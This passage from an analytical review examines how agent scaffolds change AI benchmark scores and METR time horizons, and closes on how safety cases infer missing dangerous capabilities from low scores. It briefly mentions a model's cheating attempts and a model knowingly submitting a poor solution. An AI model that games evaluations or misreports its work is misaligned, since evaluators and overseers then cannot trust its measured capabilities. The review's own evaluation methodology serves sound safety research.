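| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Scaffolds account for 88% of the variance in scores, the interaction between model and scaffold for 9%, and models for 3%. The scaffold averages lie −4.9, −0.1 and 5.1 points from the overall average, a mean squared difference of 16.7. The model averages lie 0.06, 0.89 and −0.94 points away, a mean squared difference of about 0.6. The interaction is what remains of each score after accounting for the model's average and the scaffold's advantage. For example, GLM-5.1's average plus the full scaffold's advantage is 63.2, but it scored 65.5 in that scaffold, which leaves 2.3. The squares of the nine remainders average 1.8.

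The headline ratio of 7.8 comes from a different calculation. Zhang and colleagues took the variance of each model's three scores and averaged over the models, which gives 18.48. They then took the variance within each scaffold and averaged over the scaffolds, which gives 2.37. But one model's scores vary across scaffolds because of both *b* and *g*, and scores within one scaffold vary because of both *a* and *g*. The interaction is therefore on both sides of the ratio:

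$$\frac{16.7 + 1.8}{0.6 + 1.8} \approx 7.8.$$

Excluding the interaction would raise the ratio from 7.8 to about 30. The paper's decomposition formula defines the model and scaffold terms without the interaction, so 7.8 is the more conservative of the two figures its data could support.

The choice of models affects the result more than the choice of formula. Zhang and colleagues picked these three because they scored almost the same on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). They limit their claim to models of comparable capability, but choosing such models keeps the model variance small. If Kimi had scored ten points lower in every scaffold, the model variance would have been 29 instead of 0.6, with no change in the other two terms, and it would have exceeded the scaffold variance.

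The scaffold variance depends just as much on which scaffolds are included. The minimal scaffold was deliberately bare, and agents using it often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps or broke other tests. Without that scaffold, the scaffold variance falls from 16.7 to 6.7 and the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3. That is still a large effect, given that the two remaining scaffolds both compress the history and retry failed calls.

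The two runs in each cell differ by at most one point, which is surprisingly little. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, and at that rate two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by about 3.5 points. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why their runs agree so closely. If their scores were really as noisy as that rate implies, chance alone would produce about 0.7 squared points of model variance and 1.4 of interaction, close to the measured 0.6 and 1.8. Chance would produce only about 0.7 of scaffold variance, far below the measured 16.7, so the scaffold effect is real whether the noise is that large or as small as the two runs suggest.

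The ranking reversals are more vulnerable to noise. GPT-5.4 ranks first in the minimal scaffold, Kimi in the improved one and GLM in the full one. Zhang and colleagues compared three pairs of models across three pairs of scaffolds and counted six reversals in nine comparisons. Three of the six depend on one of two half-point leads, each equal to one more task solved in 200 attempts. Both leads were ties in the first run.

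Six is also the highest possible count. With three scaffolds, at least two must agree on which of two models is better, so each pair of models can reverse at most twice. If all three models were equally good, random noise would produce 4.5 reversals on average, because each of the nine comparisons would have a 50% chance of showing one. A high count can therefore mean that the models are too close to rank. The best evidence for a real reversal is that GLM scored 2.5 points below Kimi in the improved scaffold and 5 points above it in the full one. With the usual noise, that 7.5-point change would be about two standard deviations, which is only suggestive given that it is the largest change in nine comparisons.

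### Large gaps in public results

The largest differences come from public leaderboards. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran the same models on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds: SWE-agent, which was built for code repair, and its own generalist scaffold. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points. These gaps are too large to be chance, but they are between a specialist scaffold and one in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

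Differences in scores between scaffolds can also come from defects in a scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues excluded one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark after run logs showed that benchmark data had leaked into the scaffold. Without the logs, the leak's effect on scores would have looked like an effect of the scaffold's design.

Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold changed scores on the ordinary SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. In the same article, Epoch AI describes the choice of hosting company as the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models. If Kimi K2 Thinking ran on different hosts in the two tests, part of its 15-point difference may come from the hosts.

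Zhang and colleagues also use results from SWE-bench Pro. The six leading models there scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it moved to Claude Code. They treat the ratio of that gain to the spread between models, about two, as a lower bound on the importance of scaffolds in these data, but including weaker models would widen the spread and lower the ratio. The six leaders on any leaderboard are close together because they are selected for their high scores.

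Gundlach and colleagues used a broader sample, with 18 models and most of the benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They converted success rates to logits and predicted them from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which together explained about 52% of the variance after a correction for the number of variables. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. When they added both, the order in which they added them made little difference.

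The regression accounts for cost first, which removes part of the difference between strong and weak models because stronger models tend to be more expensive. The result shows that, at a given price, the scaffold predicts the score better than the model does. It doesn't show that scaffolds cause more of the raw difference between scores. Most of the leaderboard's scaffolds were also run on only one benchmark, so many combinations are missing. Gundlach and colleagues call the work a first pass and had Claude Opus carry out the analysis under their guidance.

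Changing the scaffold also changed how models ranked on some benchmarks. On GAIA, two randomly chosen models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the rankings mostly held. On CORE-Bench Hard, the ranking in Claude Code was roughly the reverse of the ranking in the benchmark's own scaffold, but this result probably depends on few models because the Claude Code runs used Claude models.

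### Grids of existing scaffolds

Three research groups have since published results for scaffolds that people already use, running each model with every scaffold. In *Harness-Bench*, a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models and by 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Averaged over the eight strongest models, six of the seven scaffolds scored between 67.3 and 68.7, and the seventh, Nanobot, scored 64.4. Models with higher scores generally varied less across scaffolds.

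Those scores give partial credit. Yao and colleagues also counted the tasks on which an agent met every requirement. GLM-5.3's share of fully completed tasks was 13.5 points higher in OpenCode than in Codex, though its average scores differed by only 1.7. To test whether matching scaffolds to models is worthwhile, they chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and tried it on another. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed the average score by at most 0.14. The gain was small despite gaps of several points between a model's best and worst scaffolds, probably because the best scaffold on one set of tasks was often not the best on the next.

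*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four scaffolds on 67 workplace tasks that mix languages, such as turning a Japanese receipt into an English spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 69.8 out of 100 in Codex to 92.3 in Claude Code, while GLM-5.1 stayed between 78.1 and 79.0 in all four scaffolds. The two Claude models account for more than half of the interaction between model and scaffold, largely because both did badly in Codex. Each score is the best of three runs, which favors agents whose results vary more from run to run. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, the text reports that GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw gained 13.1 points from taking the best of three attempts at each task, but the results table shows a gain of 4.0.

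The clearest interactions between model and scaffold are in the grid from *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026), which paired five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks and ran each task once. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In a lean scaffold called PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance, so the ranking may not have reversed. The interaction is much harder to attribute to chance, because the gap between the two models shifted by 24 tasks from one scaffold to the other.

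Run logs suggest how a scaffold can suit one model and hinder another. On an image-editing task in PI, Kimi K3 started a program in a way that left it waiting indefinitely for input. PI's shell has no default time limit, so the model received no further signal and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output. In another scaffold, openJiuwen, the shell reported a timeout after 300 seconds, and Kimi found its mistake, checked the image and passed. GPT-6 Astra was less exposed to this problem because it set its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in PI. Some differences have causes other than the scaffolds' design. Errors in the provider's data stream cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in PI, and the researchers counted these as failures by the scaffold to handle the errors.

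The October study also gives some evidence on whether models do best in their own developer's scaffold. Claude got its best score in Claude Code on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.9 points higher in OpenHands than in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra never got its best score in Codex. With one run per task, only the 7.9-point difference is large enough to be of much interest, and it amounts to five tasks.

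### Thirty-six research tasks

Li, Yang and colleagues studied much longer tasks, giving agents 2 to 12 hours to improve a piece of AI research or engineering, such as a trained model or a slow program. A checker scored the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a weak starting version and an expert's solution. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code three times on each of 36 tasks in three settings: Claude Code, OpenCode, and the scaffold made by the model's developer. For Opus, that scaffold is Claude Code, so it ran in only two different scaffolds.

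No model's score differed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds when only the best of the three runs on each task was counted. The average over the three runs differed more. Kimi's average was 0.055 and 0.046 higher in the other two scaffolds than in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5's was 0.019 and 0.014 higher. Opus ranked first, GPT-5.5 second and Kimi third in every scaffold on both measures. Among the seven models tested in Claude Code, the gap between the strongest and weakest was 0.237 on the average and 0.122 on the best of three, so the largest scaffold effect was roughly a quarter of the range between models.

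Scoring an agent by the best of three runs can understate the effect of a scaffold. If a scaffold lowers an agent's chance of success from 90% to 70%, the chance of at least one success in three runs falls only from 99.9% to 97.3%. Li, Yang and colleagues describe the scaffold's effect as one of stability, because it changed how often an agent found a good solution more than it changed how good the best solution was. The average score across runs is the relevant figure for a user who runs the agent once.

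In the same study, a scaffold built for the job could do better than the existing products. An automatic process rewrote parts of Claude Code after inspecting the work of the model LongCat-2.0 on three tasks. The new version included instructions to work out what the checker rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls and restore the best result before finishing. LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other optimisation tasks. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03, and there was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

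Other studies also found small effects. Liu and Han found an average difference of 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Huang and Sun in which scores varied more across models than across scaffolds, and a lean scaffold kept its accuracy at a lower cost.

### Why the studies disagree

Applying the same calculation to the published grids removes most of the disagreement. The table gives the variance of each term in squared points and the ratio as Zhang and colleagues compute it, with the interaction in both the numerator and the denominator.

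| Grid | Models | Scaffolds | Interaction and noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 models × 3 scaffolds | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| The same without the minimal scaffold | 0.3 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Yao and colleagues, 10 × 7 | 27 | 6 | 20 | 0.5 |
| The same without the two weakest models | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Li, Liu and colleagues, 8 × 4 | 17 | 7 | 15 | 0.7 |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, TUA-Bench, 5 × 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 1.0 |
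| Li, Zhou and colleagues, ALE-CLI, 5 × 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4, 5 × 4 | 295 | 6 | 33 | 0.1 |

Outside the May grid, the ratio never exceeds 1.1. Noise adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1, so the true ratios may be somewhat further from 1 than these figures. But noise cannot explain why the May result is so much higher than the rest.

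The range of models compared explains most of the difference between grids. In the table, scaffold variance differs by a factor of about ten between grids, while model variance ranges from 0.3 to 295. On Terminal-Bench 4, average scores ran from 7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 54% for GPT-6 Astra, a gap that no change of scaffold could close. Removing just two models from Yao and colleagues' grid cuts the model variance from 27 to 1.9. It also cuts the interaction from 20 to 2.6, because Qwen's failures in two scaffolds had produced most of it. Any claim that scaffolds matter more or less than models therefore needs to state which models the researchers compared. A better scaffold may improve scores more than switching among the three leading models, but probably not more than switching from a small open model to a leading one.

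The size of the effect also depends on which scaffolds a study compares. Among the eight strongest models in *Harness-Bench*, removing Nanobot lowers the scaffold variance from 1.7 to 0.2. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared specialist with generalist scaffolds, and the May grid included a scaffold that lacked basic error handling. The August study compared only mature coding products, whose developers have probably copied each other's most useful features. Its small effects are good evidence about the choice between such products, but little evidence about tests run in a crude scaffold.

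In the grids of existing scaffolds, the interaction between model and scaffold is larger than the scaffold term in every row but one. Some of this is noise and some comes from measuring in percentage points, but the 24-task shift between Claude and GPT is too large to be explained by either. As with the memory settings on ARC-AGI-3, no fixed correction for the scaffold would suit every model.

The type of task somewhat affects how much the scaffold changes scores, though this effect is hard to isolate because the studies also used different models and scaffolds. Li, Zhou and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they kept both the same. Kimi K3 scored 24.8 points higher in openJiuwen than in PI on 19 life-science tasks, and 2.3 points lower on 18 tasks in computing and mathematics. In *Harness-Bench*, Kimi's scores ranged from 60.0 to 69.5 on general tasks and from 28.1 to 72.7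 on tasks with images or other media, though only 26 tasks were of this second type. The long research tasks of the August study may reduce scaffold effects, because an agent that has hours to work and gets repeated feedback from a checker has many chances to recover. Scaffold effects on code repair vary between studies. On the same benchmark, the May grid showed differences of 8.5 to 13 points, while Liu and Han found almost none. The two studies differed mainly in how bare their weakest scaffold was.

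Scaffolds also matter more when cost is taken into account. Gundlach and colleagues found cases in which a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy as the generalist one for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that falling prices would take about two years to produce the same saving. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the tasks in PI at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94. The five-task difference in score may be chance, but the fourfold difference in cost over 63 tasks probably isn't. Vats and Golev's 40-fold difference in tokens, with similar success rates, also suggests that scaffolds affect cost more than scores, although their token counts may not be comparable.

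## Scaffolds and the length of tasks a model can complete

A scaffold can affect every step of a task, so its effect on success can grow with the task's length.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has 50 steps and all of them must succeed. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it completes the task about 61% of the time. Halving the error rate in this way roughly doubles the length of task the agent has an even chance of completing, from about 34 steps to about 69.

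This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that no error can be undone. A scaffold that checks the work breaks the last assumption. If the agent gets a step right with probability *p*, and the scaffold repairs a share *r* of the errors but spoils a share *s* of the correct steps, the step ends up right with probability

$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)r.$$

With *p* = 98%, a check that repairs half the errors without spoiling any correct steps raises the success rate per step to 99%, and success over 50 steps rises from 36% to 61%. If the check also spoils one correct step in a hundred, success over 50 steps is only 37%. Correct steps are so much more common than errors that a few false alarms can cancel the benefit. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that prompting models to reconsider their answers can spoil correct ones, and recommends that evaluators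 record spoiled answers as well as repaired errors.

Errors are not always independent either. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that earlier mistakes raised the later error rates of models that answered without private reasoning, while Qwen3's accuracy stayed relatively stable up to turn 100 when it reasoned first. The effect of earlier mistakes therefore depends on the model as well as on what history the scaffold keeps.

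Repeated runs also show that many failures are not random. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

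### The time horizon and its slope

METR's time horizon expresses an agent's success on tasks of many lengths as a single length. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, uses estimates for the others, and takes the human time as the task's length. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

$$P = \sigma\big(b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big).$$

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is the slope, which is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the length doubles. At *t* = *h* the bracket is zero, so the agent succeeds half the time. When an agent solves a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

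*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, treats the time horizon as a property of the whole agent, which includes the scaffold as well as the model. METR now uses a small development set to choose the scaffold for each model before running the main test. Scoring rules also affect the measured horizon. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

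If a better scaffold adds *d* logits at every length, then

$$b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t) + d = b\big(\log_2(h \cdot 2^{d/b}) - \log_2 t\big).$$

The new curve has the same shape as the old one, but its horizon is longer by a factor of 2^(*d*/*b*). For example, if *b* = 0.7, a scaffold that adds 0.7 logits, enough to raise success on a task from 50% to 67%, would double the horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, so this scaffold would be equivalent to about four months of progress in models. At the rate since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, it would be equivalent to about three months.

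A real agent's slope can be calculated from its published horizons. A success rate of 80% corresponds to 1.39 logits, so *b* is 1.39 divided by the number of doublings between the 80% and 50% horizons. The table uses METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as reported in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, and for Claude Opus 4.6, from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Three of the four Opus horizons are approximate because they are worked back from figures METR had adjusted for noise.

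| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope *b* | Effect of 0.7 logits on the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 min | 20 min | 0.95 | × 1.7 |
| Opus 4.6, slope shared by all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min | 0.58 | × 2.3 |
| Opus 4.6, its own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 0.41 | × 3.2 |

The same gain in logits lengthens the horizon by 70% on the steepest curve and more than triples it on the shallowest. METR found that a slope shared by all models predicted held-out results better than separate slopes did, so 2.3 is probably a better estimate for Opus 4.6 than 3.2.

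A scaffold may help more at some task lengths than at others. A memory feature may help only once the history fills the context window, while better handling of badly formatted requests could help on short tasks too. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. With no failures on very easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A scaffold that prevented only careless failures on short tasks could therefore lower an agent's headline 50% horizon.

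The slope also gives a rough test of whether errors compound at a constant rate. If they did, the 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is close to that, at 36%, but Opus 4.6's is about 10%, or 19% with the shared slope. Opus lost less from each doubling of length than a constant error rate would predict. Its error rate may have fallen as a run went on, or the tasks of each length may have varied widely in difficulty, and the curve fits either explanation. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that the failure rate within a task can be identified from repeated runs but not from time-horizon curves.

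### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Critics of the time horizons METR reports have pointed out that METR usually tests models in its own general scaffolds, while developers have put far more work into products such as Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR tested whether this affects the horizons by measuring Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and several raters choose among them.

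The baseline estimates appear to come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes (95% interval 170 to 729) and GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes (117 to 480). METR compared the scaffolds with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the data. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with the baseline scaffold in 50.7% of resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex in 14.5%. METR found no significant difference between scaffolds for either model.

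The test could still have missed a large effect. Each baseline interval spans about two doublings, which implies a standard deviation of about half a doubling. If the errors in the two scaffolds' horizons were independent, one horizon would have to be nearly three times the other for the difference to be significant. The errors are probably correlated, because both scaffolds faced the same tasks, and a correlation of 0.5 would lower the required ratio to about two. For Opus 4.5, where the two scaffolds had almost equal horizons, Claude Code's true effect could therefore be anything from halving the horizon to doubling it. A doubling would equal four months of progress at the rate since 2023. With the shared slope of 0.58, it would also raise the success rate on a task at the original horizon from 50% to 64%.

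The GPT-5 result is more informative because it favored Triframe. If the resamples were roughly normally distributed and the correlation was again 0.5, Triframe's estimated horizon was about 1.5 times Codex's, and Codex's true horizon is unlikely to be more than about 1.4 times Triframe's.

METR checked several other explanations for why the products had no advantage. It gave each model the same token limit in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus in Claude Code still seemed to be improving as it neared the limit, so METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed. METR also inspected tasks on which the products did much worse and rescored correct answers that the scorer had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It acknowledges that its versions of the products were "still rough around the edges" and that more prompting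 not to give up early might have helped moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a model made for Codex, might have done better there than GPT-5, though METR doubts that its time horizon would have been more than twice as long.

Judging from the run logs, Codex and Claude Code seem suited to a different kind of work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once worked through a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and often check the work, whereas its tests have no user. *CEO-Bench* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a simulated business that runs for 500 days. With the same model, Claude Code and Codex took far fewer turns per simulated day than a minimal scaffold and performed worse. The paper suggests that their software-engineering prompts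 were responsible, but does not test this.

Earlier METR trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had not shown major improvements either. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each product was compared with the better of METR's two scaffolds for its model. METR's tracker now lists Claude Code and Codex among the scaffolds METR may choose during development, but its updates up to May 2026 include no further direct comparison.

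METR made a more sensitive comparison when it moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the same tasks in both systems, with slightly different scaffolds and prompts. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. The intervals overlapped heavily, but when METR compared success rates task by task, both models did significantly better in Vivaria. METR considers this reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. On the newer task suite, however, the two systems gave nearly the same horizons for GPT-4o (6 and 5 minutes) and o3 (116 and 119 minutes). Comparing results task by task removes much of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks, so the same analysis of Claude Code and Codex could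 detect smaller effects than comparing horizons can.

### Auditing each subtask

In both Claude Code and ReAct, the model decides when it has finished. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) proposes adding an independent check during the run. A manager reads a record of the task so far and defines one subtask, with conditions for completing it. An executor does the subtask in a fresh context. An auditor, which can inspect the files and screens but not change them, then checks what has been done. The manager updates the record from the audit rather than from the executor's claims, and the executor's conversation is discarded.

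Ma and colleagues ran Qwen 3.7-Plus in plain Claude Code and in the new loop, where Claude Code still did the executor's work. On WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks that need both a screen and a command line, the pass rate rose from 51.8% to 80.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three attempts at each task, it rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. A third result, a rise from 2.8% to 8.3% on the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, is not a fair comparison because the baseline agent could use only the screen, while the new one also had a command line.

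The Terminal-Bench results show which tasks gained and which did not.

| Type of task | Attempts | Solved, plain Claude Code | Solved, with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 78 | 55 | 65 |
| System administration | 27 | 16 | 24 |
| Scientific computing | 24 | 9 | 13 |
| Data science | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| File operations | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Model training | 12 | 9 | 8 |
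| Video processing | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Auditing helped most with system administration. An agent may install a program correctly but forget to make it available to other users, and an auditor can find that omission by inspecting the machine. In mathematics, the difficulty is more often in a single piece of reasoning. Ma and colleagues conclude that auditing can detect a wrong result but cannot supply an ability that the model lacks. That is plausible, but the four kinds of task that got worse had only seven fewer successes in total, which could be chance. Auditing can also confirm a mistake. Some data-science tasks have hidden pass marks, and an auditor that misreads the task in the same way as the executor will approve the wrong answer.

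On WeaveBench, the audits helped most where the plain scaffold did badly. In design, the pass rate rose from 20% to 80%, while in desktop applications it rose only from 83% to 89% and the average score fell slightly. Qwen had scored almost nothing on six of the 17 game tasks, and its scores on all six rose to between 0.30 and 0.92, but its scores fell slightly on several tasks it had done well. In one web task, the plain agent kept returning to an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps. The new scaffold recorded the failure and sent later executors to collect the missing evidence, which raised the score from 0.59 to 0.92.

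Some of the WeaveBench gain may come from extra work, because the audited agent used 2.3 times as many tokens. On Terminal-Bench it used 24% fewer, so extra work probably doesn't explain the gain there. Ma and colleagues compared only the complete loop with plain Claude Code, so their results don't separate the effect of the auditor from that of the fresh contexts. The Terminal-Bench gain is about 0.39 logits. If a scaffold added that much at every task length in METR's test, the horizon would be about 1.6 times as long, assuming the shared slope. METR's comparison of Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds could easily have missed an effect of that size, so its null result is compatible with the Terminal-Bench gain.

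### Comparing a full run with its stages

Higher success with a new scaffold does not reveal whether the model had been failing at individual steps or at putting them together. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, proposed a way to separate the two in July 2026. The evaluator divides a long task into stages, each with its own test of success, and prepares a checkpoint for each stage in which all the earlier work is correct. The same agent, with the same model, scaffold and tools, starts from each checkpoint. If it passes stage *i* with probability *q_i*, and the task has one fixed path, the predicted success rate for the whole task is

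$$P_{\text{expected}} = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n.$$

The evaluator makes this prediction before running the agent on the whole task without help, and then calculates what Peng and colleagues call the horizon residual:

$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}.$$

In the paper's example, an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time from a clean start, so it should complete all four 41% of the time. If it does, compounding alone explains why it fails more often on the long task. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is 1.41, and something about the full run has made the later repairs harder. Earlier edits may have damaged the code, or the agent may have lost track of its goal. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it recovered from errors that the formula treats as final.

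In two benchmarks that Peng and colleagues review, agents did much worse when they had to build on their own earlier work. In ChainSWE, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when all earlier fixes in the project were correct, but only 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Of 663 later failures in the continuous runs, 318 were on bugs that the same agents had fixed when the earlier fixes were correct. Some of those 318 could be due to chance, because an agent that fixes a bug once may fail on a second attempt. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, while the best score for continuous work on one codebase was 38%. Part of this gap may arise because the chances of failure at each stage accumulate over the full task. Neither benchmark includes a full-task prediction, calculated by multiplying the stage results, to compare with the actual score.

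Peng and colleagues also warn that scaffold events that accompany failure don't necessarily cause it. In SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very large software projects, none of the 71 runs that compacted their history passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. That difference is too large to be chance, but a struggling agent produces a longer history and is more likely to need compaction. An evaluator would have to run the same tasks with and without compaction to find out whether it causes failures.

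Estimating the residual takes many full runs when success is rare. With 100 attempts at each stage and 100 at the full task, the four-repair example gives a residual of 1.41 with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.0, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only ten successful full runs. Checkpoints can also reveal how to divide up the task, which an agent in a full run must work out for itself, and an agent's own valid solution to one stage may not fit the prepared start of the next. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend trying several reasonable divisions and trusting the result only if the residual keeps the same sign. They found no study that carries out the whole procedure. The procedure would also be hard to apply to METR's longest tasks, since METR chooses tasks that do not split easily into independent pieces.

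### When the model is at fault and when the execution is

Evaluators can use the stage results to look for the cause of a long-task failure. If an agent often fails a stage even from a clean checkpoint, with enough time and the right tools, the likely cause is the model's skill at that step. The evaluator should still try another scaffold before blaming the model, because a missing tool would also cause repeated failure. Ma and colleagues' audits would help little with such a stage unless the model could succeed on a later attempt.

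If an agent passes each stage of a long task at a high rate, and its success rate on the full task matches the product of those pass rates, then it has shown no further weakness on long tasks. It fails because small error rates compound across stages. Either a more accurate model or a scaffold that repairs errors would lengthen the tasks it can complete.

The failure is in execution when an agent does well on each stage but completes the full task much less often than the product of its stage success rates predicts. Execution depends on both the model and the scaffold, so the evaluator needs to measure this gap again with the same model in a second scaffold. Suppose the four-repair agent still passes each stage 80% of the time in the new scaffold, but now completes the full task 35% of the time instead of 10%. The model's skill at each repair has not changed, so most of the shortfall came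 from how the first scaffold ran the task. If the full-task success rate stays near 10% in several well-made scaffolds, the more likely cause is the model's own difficulty in working from a long or faulty history.

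## From a low score to the claim that a model lacks a capability

A model can fail a task in several well-made scaffolds and still complete it in one that nobody has tried. This is a particular problem in safety testing, where developers use low scores as evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous.

### What a success shows and what a failure shows

When an agent breaks into a test server, the evaluator has to rule out a lucky guess, a leaked answer and a solution written into the scaffold. After those checks, success in one scaffold is enough to establish that the model can break into such a server, even if it fails in other scaffolds.

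A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with that scaffold and budget. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 after OpenAI changed two memory settings. To prove that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator would have to show that it fails in every possible scaffold.

Some safety claims are nevertheless this broad. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", which tests alone could never establish. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) recommends treating any measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound, because later techniques may improve that capability.

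### The best reachable score

A claim that tests can support has to specify who would use the model and with what resources. Let *S*(*m*, *h*) be the expected score of model *m* in scaffold *h*, and let *H*(*a*, *B*, *T*) be all the scaffolds that actor *a* could build or obtain with budget *B* by time *T*. The best reachable score is then

$$S^*(m; a, B, T) = \max_{h \in H(a, B, T)} S(m, h).$$

A safety claim requires this quantity to stay below the threshold. A beginner working alone for a weekend will probably use a ready-made scaffold, so *H* is small. A well-funded group can hire engineers and try hundreds of designs, so *H* is larger. *H* also grows over time even if the actor does nothing, because other people publish better scaffolds.

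If the actor could also have built the tester's scaffold, the measured score is a lower bound on *S*\*, apart from noise. If the tester has tools that the actor could never get, the measured score may be higher than any score the actor could reach.

Someone who has the model's weights can also train it further, so for that actor the maximum has to cover modified versions of the model as well as scaffolds. An actor can also use the budget for repeated attempts. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Repeated attempts help an actor who can recognise a success and loses little from each failure, but not one whose first failure would raise the alarm.

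### The inability argument

The argument from a low score to a missing capability has three premises:

1. The measured score *s* is below the threshold τ.
2. Better elicitation will add at most a margin Δ before the next test.
3. The measured score plus the margin is still below the threshold.

If all three are true, the best reachable score will stay below the threshold until the next test. The third premise is arithmetic, here in logits:

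$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \Delta < \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

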